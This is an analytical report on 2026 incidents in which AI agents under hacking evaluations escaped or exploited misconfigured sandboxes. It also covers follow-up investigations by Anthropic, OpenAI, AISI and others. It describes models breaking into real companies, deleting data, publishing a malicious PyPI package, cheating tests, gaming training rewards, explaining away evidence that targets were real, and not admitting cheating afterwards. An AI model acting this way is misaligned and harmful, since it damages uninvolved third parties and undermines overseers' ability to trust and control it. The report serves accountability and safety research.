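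OpenAI could redact any information that was not public. The investigators state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Their openness about these terms makes the report more trustworthy, but it also shows how much such an investigation depends on the company that invited it.

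The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators found no case in which it lied but were not confident that they would have noticed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter rogue AI, and judges that the approach fell short.

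The investigators say the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. They are probably right, and their manual checks did catch errors. But the choice of model was a weakness, which they could have reduced by having a second model read the transcripts. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have kept the transcripts confidential, and Hugging Face had already used one to analyze its side of the attack.

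A different criticism concerns the choice of questions. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that when investigations focus on the models' behavior and neglect the design of the test and management's decisions, they risk making the company's defense for it. They were writing about official inquiries, but the objection applies here too. The period under investigation included the June 27 decision to let the test continue, but the investigators' questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Wijk and colleagues list these exclusions and do not claim to have judged the company's conduct. One of their seven questions did concern the test itself. At OpenAI's request, they examined whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behavior.

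### Tasks that no model had solved

The investigators concluded that it had. Wang and colleagues had warned in their paper that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit. They did not have a working attack for every task, and the models in their study together solved 239 of the 898. OpenAI found 198 tasks for which no model had produced a correct answer in its own, much larger set of attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

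Tasks that no model solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If that is right, models must have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. They could have used a different flaw or cheated, and a scorer that checks only the flag would not have detected either.

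According to the investigators, an agent with an impossible task concluded that the flaw was useless and began looking for other versions of the software or for hints online. This led it to the package mirror, its route out of the sandbox, where it found other agents with the same problem.

Agents that could work longer were also more likely to end up on the message board, and OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. The 93% partly reflects longer runs, because agents with impossible tasks kept going while those with solvable tasks could finish and stop. Shorter runs would reduce the risk but also hide ability, since Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks between the second and sixth hour in tests by Wang and colleagues.

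Removing the impossible tasks would take fewer resources, but evaluators would first have to identify them, and it is hard to prove that nobody can exploit a flaw. Evaluators could also stop counting every early exit, such as those of Claude Opus 4.7, as a failure. A correct judgment that a task is impossible scores no higher than a failed attempt, which favors models that never give up.

OpenAI's training had rewarded similar persistence. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. It nevertheless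 calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. OpenAI's findings show that each of these had already appeared in training, though the combination may have been rare.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

A case at AISI shows that an impossible task can have this effect without a message board or hundreds of other agents. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, a configuration error had made one of its hacking tests unsolvable. The model being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and no information leaked.

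AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. A monitoring model found that every tested model tried to cheat. It may have missed some attempts, so AISI regards its rates as minimums. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear trend between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It infers that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, which fits what OpenAI found in its own training runs.

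OpenAI's agents had discussed their deceptions openly, but the models AISI tested often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning. This suggests that programs that read only a model's reasoning will miss some cheating. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. Evaluators often lack time for this review before a release, and it does not always make a result reliable. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI cites as an example of how the problem can undermine a test.

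## Test environments left connected to the internet: Irregular and its clients

The security company Irregular designs simulated networks and attack scenarios for AI developers and tests their models in them before release. In hacking tests it built, the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so models did not have to get past a barrier such as the package mirror that stood between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have each confirmed that their models used such a connection to break into real organizations. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, but nobody noticed any of the cases until late July.

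### How Anthropic found the break-ins

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began using AI agents to search the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found signs of internet access that same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 searched.

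On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organizations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30. A spokesperson declined to name any of the three, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, about three months before the earliest of the others. Anthropic found it in August in a further set of runs with internet access, while assembling transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. In September, Anthropic reported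 that this search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. By then it had notified everyone affected.

The second search was much broader than the first, and it reassuringly found all four incidents again. But four known cases are a small sample for testing such a large search, and Anthropic's wording does not rule out milder cases. The January incident was also discovered only because Anthropic had agreed to show its transcripts to an outsider.

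### What the Claude models did

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks. Each prompt set no scope and incorrectly stated that there was no internet access. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Claude worked alone in all of them, without a message board like the one OpenAI's agents shared.

Anthropic judged in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had done the most serious damage. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic does not say how many records Claude deleted or whether the company could restore them.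 In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 harmed a company that was not mentioned in the exercise. It reached the internet within about 30 actions, using credentials it found inside the exercise. It then spent most of the run trying to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, so that the fictional target would install it. To open a PyPI account, it looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one, then found a free email service that worked. It published the package roughly 1,400 actions into the run. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it and run its code.

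In July, Anthropic identified one of those systems as a security company's malware scanner. It now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. If so, the package probably never reached an ordinary programmer's computer. But one company had left working credentials within reach of the untrusted software its scanner was meant to contain. The scanner leaked them, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. Claude continued until the session timed out, when it was preparing another package.

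The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's web application with basic, well-known techniques. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and ended the attack. This was the best outcome of the first three incidents, although the model had already broken in when it stopped.

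Anthropic has published much less about the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic does not describe those third parties, what the model took or how the run ended. Its preliminary view is that the incident was no more severe than the other three, and METR will examine all four.

In at least three of the incidents, the exercise had another fault besides the open internet connection. Two of the models had trouble reaching the system they were supposed to attack, and a third could not quit. OpenAI's agents were in much the same position with their impossible ExploitGym tasks. Evaluators could give models less reason to use an open connection by confirming before each run that the target is reachable and by giving the model a way to give up, though neither step would close the connection.

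Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model. By September it also faulted the models for how they judged whether their targets were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular informed OpenAI of a similar incident on July 29, two days after it heard from Anthropic. OpenAI's August 4 disclosure describes events much like those involving Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness in the real website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model, date the tests or say how many runs were involved.

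Meta confirmed its case the next day, after the technology news site The Information had reported it. A spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal environment of the company it entered, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta has not published a technical account showing how much the model changed.

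Irregular told reporters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Both points fit Meta's account. Meta's model, like Claude, had an open connection to the internet.

CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* called the Meta incident the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company, although Anthropic alone had already reported three break-ins.

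### Irregular's own account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, deals mainly with the exercise that contained the name clash. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers chose a company name that they believed was fictional, but their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. The model's instructions included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network.

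Models stayed inside the simulation in nearly all runs. In a few, they targeted the real domain, usually hundreds of steps into the exercise. One model also reached another site with a similar name, where it found credentials that someone had posted publicly. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs.

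The post is less convincing on how many separate problems there were. Irregular writes that the public disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, that this issue came from a single scenario, and that the cases are "not materially separate incidents." That fairly describes OpenAI's case, and perhaps Meta's, but not Anthropic's. Each of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved a different fictional scenario, and Anthropic reported a name clash in only one. The incidents all involved an unintended internet connection, but they did not all come from one exercise. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

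A better check of company names would have protected the company whose name Irregular used by accident, but it would not have prevented the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. Woodward also noted that Irregular gave three different explanations for the clash: human error, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the exercise is designed. He thought Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run addressed only the last of these. That seems a little harsh, since a second check might also catch what the first one missed.

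Irregular argues that its logs are hard to monitor because a hacking test is supposed to be full of attacks, and ordinary security tools flag nearly all of them. Anyone judging a model's conduct from a transcript faces this problem, but it explains less well why nobody noticed the internet connection. In an environment meant to be sealed, any successful contact with an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is doing. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that it seemed "like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

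Irregular says that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, so a connection that is a fault in one test may be intended in another. Staff who are used to seeing outbound traffic could easily overlook it in a test that should have none. Irregular has not said whether this happened.

The Record also criticized Irregular for not giving a total number of incidents, and Irregular's post does use phrases such as "a handful" throughout. The Record was wrong to say that Irregular had not disclosed whether it notified the third parties, because Irregular writes that it made sure the affected parties were notified. At the time, neither Irregular nor its clients had said publicly whether they had informed any regulator.

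### Google's three companies

In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, and Google confirmed it. Irregular had also run the test in which this happened. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Irregular meant to keep the exercise on its own servers but misconfigured it, which let the models reach the internet. It had also given the made-up target the name of a real company. Gemini found login credentials for two of the companies in public software repositories and got into the third by guessing passwords. It reportedly took no information from any of them, apparently because it had identified these as the wrong systems.

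The cause was therefore of the same kind as in the other developers' cases, and Gemini also had an open path to the internet. Some coverage described an escape, including the headline of Moon (2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, but Moon, too, attributes the hacks to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

Google's models may have been working on the same exercise, but this is less certain. The name clash and the publicly posted credentials both match Irregular's description. However, Irregular described attacks on one real domain and one similarly named site, while Gemini entered three companies. Either Irregular's August account omits at least one of those break-ins, or Google's test belonged to a different scenario.

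Google's case also casts doubt on whether Irregular meant that account to be complete. Irregular's post began by saying that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers." Google had not commented publicly by then, although it had known about the hacks since the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Later in the post, Irregular wrote only that it had wanted to let "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. Anyone who relied on the opening would have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers affected.

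Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately." TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping the matter quiet for months. The hacks stayed out of the news for about four months, but Google knew of them for only about seven weeks of that time.

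Adkins' explanation is incomplete. If Gemini withdrew once it recognized where it was, that was good behavior, and better than that of Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was real and continued. But Gemini had still used other people's credentials and guessed a password to get in. Its restraint also doesn't show whether the test environment was secure, which other developers and evaluators needed to know. Anthropic published the basic fault on July 30, so Google's silence probably did not stop anyone from fixing it, but it did conceal how many of Irregular's clients were affected.

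### One evaluator, four developers

Irregular was well established in the field before this happened. Its evaluations appear in OpenAI's system cards for models including o3 and GPT-5, and both Anthropic and the UK government use SOLVE, one of its scoring frameworks, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also mentions a joint white paper with Anthropic on protecting the systems that run AI models. The developers relied on a company they regarded as expert in this kind of security.

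Sharing an outside evaluator has advantages. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied test environments than it could build alone, and an independent assessment of its models. An evaluator that tests several developers' models can also reuse an elaborate scenario, which spreads the cost and makes results easier to compare.

The drawback is that any mistake in the scenario is reused too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several systems that seem independent. If four developers had each built their own test network, one wrong setting would have exposed only one developer's models, but at Irregular the same kind of fault affected all four.

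The same victim can also be harmed more than once. Irregular writes that "different models" attacked the real domain and that the incident involved several of its clients. Models from several leading AI developers may therefore have broken into one little-known organization with weak security that had not agreed to take part. Irregular says the site was easy for most leading models to exploit, which supports its argument that the incident is weak evidence of any one model's ability. It also means that nearly any strong model given this exercise could have done the same damage.

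Rare faults are hard for a single client to detect. Suppose one run in 10,000 leads to a break-in, which is the upper limit Irregular gives. A developer that orders 5,000 runs before a release has only about a 40% chance of getting even one break-in, assuming the runs are independent. It could finish the round without an incident and reasonably believe that the environment was sound. Irregular handles runs for many clients, so it was in a better position to notice a pattern. But it usually has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours, and a single run of the kind Anthropic described can take up to 34 hours of active work, which leaves little time for reading transcripts.

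However, once a client had found the fault, the shared evaluator helped to spread the warning. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of Anthropic's notice, and Google knew by the end of the month. Irregular also disabled the affected exercise and reviewed its logs. If the developers had used four unrelated suppliers, each would have had to discover its own problem. But Irregular's warning still depended on one client searching its own records.

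The developers' statements also do not make clear who was supposed to check the network. Meta and OpenAI point to a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic uses the same word but also refers to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner," which suggests something other than a wrong setting. It seems nobody compared Anthropic's prompt with Irregular's network. Anthropic may have assumed that a specialist firm had sealed the environment, and Irregular may have assumed that its client knew how the exercise was set up. This is an inference, since neither company has published the terms of their work together. But Irregular says it will now document each exercise's setup and assumptions and agree on them with clients, which it would have little reason to do if the agreement had been clear before.

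Anthropic also seems to have known little about at least one of the exercises. In September it was still unsure whether publishing a package on PyPI was an intended solution to the task Mythos 5 was working on. A developer that doesn't know how a task is supposed to be solved will struggle to recognize when its model has left the exercise, and can't write a prompt that states the limits accurately.

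Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." This is the most useful attitude for a developer, because a check that each party leaves to the other may never happen. Neither company tried to reach an outside address from the test machines before the first run, though this would have been easy. Both should make this check, and they need to repeat it whenever the environment changes. They also need to test any credentials that the model can find inside the exercise, because Mythos 5 used such credentials to get online. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

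Bringing all such tests in-house would not remove the problem. OpenAI ran its own sandbox for ExploitGym, and its agents still escaped. Developers would also lose the independent assessment that makes outside evaluators worth using.

The developer and the evaluator each rely on the other to watch the network, and the resulting delays harm outside organizations. Two of Anthropic's first three victims learned of the break-ins only when the company contacted them in late July. The third parties in the January case could not have heard about it from Anthropic before August, about seven months after the model entered their systems.

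## What the Claude models took to be real: Anthropic's follow-up experiments

In all four incidents at Irregular, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. A model that believed this could have attacked a real company without realizing it, in which case the harness would be mainly at fault. But the models also saw a great deal of evidence that their targets were real, and they may have disregarded it. On July 30, 2026, six days after finding the first three cases, Anthropic mainly blamed the harness. On September 9, after a much longer set of experiments, it concluded that the models were also at fault.

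### Why Anthropic changed its position

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website does not prove that a target is real. The models' task was also to attack another system, and none pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognized that a real company was involved. But it still thought Mythos 5 went too far by publishing its malicious package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

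By August 31, Anthropic had moved to an intermediate position. It named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but still thought the false prompt and the clash of company names had contributed. It had not yet established whether the models knew they were online.

In the September assessment, "biased reasoning" means reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models and does not consider them a new kind of misalignment. It changed its position mainly because in July it had inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

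### How the researchers examined the runs

The simplest method was to read the reasoning Claude writes between actions. This record is incomplete because models do not write down everything that influences them. The researchers also stopped a recorded run at a chosen point and asked the model questions, such as whether its actions could affect real people. The answers depended partly on how the questions were worded.

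To find out what had caused an action, Anthropic's researchers edited the record of a run, for example by adding evidence that a website was real, and had the model continue from that point many times. In longer continuations, another Claude model made up the results of the first model's commands. One weakness of this method is that a model may continue harmful behavior simply because the record already contains it.

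The researchers also examined activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a short written description, and another measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. The descriptions can include things that are not in the activations, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret.

Anthropic puts the most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. This choice is debatable, since both rely on the model's account of itself, which misled the company in July. The restarts deserve more weight on this question because they show what a model does when the evidence changes. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

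### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 suspected early on that its internet connection was real. It wrote that publishing a malicious package on the real registry would not be acceptable, then decided it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which was the actual year.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each command from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is limited because the copies had not seen the prompt's false statement about the internet, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result came from a real system. Part of the gap may therefore be due to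 the harness misleading the model.

The false prompt explains less well why the model's answers changed during the run, because the prompt stayed the same. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

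The restarts are the best evidence against the July explanation. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. The researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the registry was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that it might be dealing with a real system in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of them, roughly the same share as before. It changed course only when a command's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. After that, it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

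So Mythos 5 would stop for real targets, but only when it was nearly certain they were real. Anthropic thinks momentum played a part. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before the model's next action, it stopped in 90% of restarts, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This casts some doubt on the company's July view that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A rule in the opening prompt might have prevented the model from choosing this plan at all, but the experiment suggests it would have been less effective once the attack was under way.

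Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them, the translated activations indicated that the environment was real, although the model did not write this. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express, and found no sign that it was knowingly dishonest.

### The internal research model stopped by luck

The internal research model lost its target because the harness automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. It then spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet. Some evidence supported this, including replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. But the model judged only 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system in the original run, while separate copies of it judged 66% of the same evidence that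 way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

In July, Anthropic had pointed to this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. Its researchers then restarted the run from the moment the model recognized a real company and let the model take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of cases. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance at each step can add up over a long run. But if whatever kept it going at one step also kept it going at the next, it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

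This model was more willing to admit its mistakes than Mythos 5. When the researchers asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it also decided that its environment was real after all. Using the activation tools, the researchers found a consistent sign of rationalization at one point in the run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic considers this result only suggestive, too.

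Another experiment also suggests that the harness was part of the problem. The researchers added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model quit within four turns every time. When restarted from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of restarts. A way to quit would therefore have been most useful early on.

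### Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission

Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation. During the attack, it answered in 89% of cases that the target was a real company, and in 75% that it was authorized to enter the company's systems. It seems to have assumed that the company had made an arrangement with the organizers of the exercise, because the site shared the fictional target's name and the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

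Restarts confirmed that forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that its target was real. Without any changes, the model interacted with the real site in about 69% of restarts. A registration record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the figure to zero.

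Anthropic rates this Opus 4.7 run as less worrying than the Mythos 5 run, although in July it had considered the damage from Opus 4.7 the most serious. The two judgments are compatible because Opus 4.7 did a lot of harm, but a plain statement of scope would probably have prevented it. Even so, the question of whether it had permission came up in only 1.5% of the replays.

The conduct of the early version of Opus 4.6 is the easiest to excuse. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to quit seven more times. It never claimed to be in a simulation, but it took the machines it attacked to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access to a third party's system, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information before its token budget ran out. Anthropic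 has studied this run in less depth than the others.

The harness was therefore a cause in every case, because an isolated network would have protected all the victims. It is a fairly good excuse for the two Opus models, which had no statement of scope and, in one case, no way to quit, but a poor one for Mythos 5, which kept attacking even after it had written that its target might be real.

### AISI reached a similar conclusion

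Anthropic was investigating its own product, so a second opinion is valuable. AISI had seen Mythos 5 target a real software maintainer during one of AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately connected that test to the internet, so the incident was unrelated to the mistaken connection at Irregular. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how they restarted that run in a simulator.

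In long runs, a model periodically replaces the full record with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 restarts. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 restarts.

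This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to change the model's behavior. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while AISI's corrections were in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders had also become less effective within a few turns. This explanation is only a guess, because the two teams used different runs and simulators.

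Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The year 2026 came up again, in 12% of Mythos 5's answers.

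### Possible causes in training

Anthropic did not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. Many of its training tasks use imitation websites or applications, which may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution because the environment was faulty. The rate fell during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding the behavior.

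Anthropic regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of which included early exercises designed to teach the model its limits. In some of these exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. Its safety tests at the time had shown only a small difference between the two.

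Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1. The tests were simulated and graded by another model, but the result makes it harder to attribute the incident solely to a fault in Irregular's network.

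### The incident in a simulated replica

The original incidents involved only seven runs, too few to show how often a model would behave this way. Anthropic therefore built a replica in which the only solution to a hacking task lay outside the stated scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. Severely harmful actions included planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

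Both newer models did clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test, but no better than some older models. Opus 4.6 scored 21% and Opus 4.7 scored 22%, although Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company. These results make Mythos 5 look like an outlier and give little support to Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

A second replica tested whether models would try to get past a sandbox's boundary during ordinary software work. In Anthropic's results, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic nevertheless describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try.

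The researchers also restarted the real runs with newer models in place of the original ones. Mythos 5.1 held back fairly consistently. Opus 5 held back every time when restarted from the point where Mythos 5 had chosen to publish its package, but almost never from the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its target's neighbors. A model's restraint in one incident is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave in another.

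### Why a replica is weak evidence

Replicas can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that does harm in an environment it correctly identifies as fake might behave well in a real one. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it thought the people or accounts it met were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates further, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions occur in ordinary use.

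Replicas can also make a model look safer, because a model may behave well when it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test.

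GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its conduct still broke the rules of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take such behavior seriously even when a model says that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real systems. OpenAI also found models saying it outside tests, in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined.

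A model's claim that nothing around it is real therefore cannot excuse its behavior in a replica, but it does make the percentages hard to apply to real use. Comparisons between models are more reliable, but only if the models are about equally suspicious of the test, and their levels of suspicion increasingly differ.

### METR's investigation

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts from its own case. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

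METR did publish a review in October that readers could mistake for this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August. The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Later reviews should rest on more evidence, since Anthropic has agreed to give METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

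Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of its analysis before METR reports. It has not released the other transcripts, and said in July that this was to protect the organizations affected.

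## The UK AI Security Institute's test with open internet access

Like the tests at Irregular, AISI's test in July 2026 involved capable models, no cyber classifiers and a live internet connection, but AISI had made the connection on purpose. Between July 25 and 28, agents used the connection to act against real people and organizations, and one made a sustained attempt to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code.

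### Why the test was online

The exercise compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks), one already in use and one new. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, the agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

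AISI switched off the classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It wanted internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it, and partly because the agents needed to download tools.

Downloading tools requires access to a limited set of sites, mostly to read from them, whereas imitating a human attacker could justify almost any contact with the outside world, including with strangers. AISI provided a connection broad enough for imitating an attacker, although the data the agents had to find was inside the range. The institute could never have allowed a model to deceive a real developer just to learn whether it could, so much of this access added risk without letting AISI properly measure anything more.

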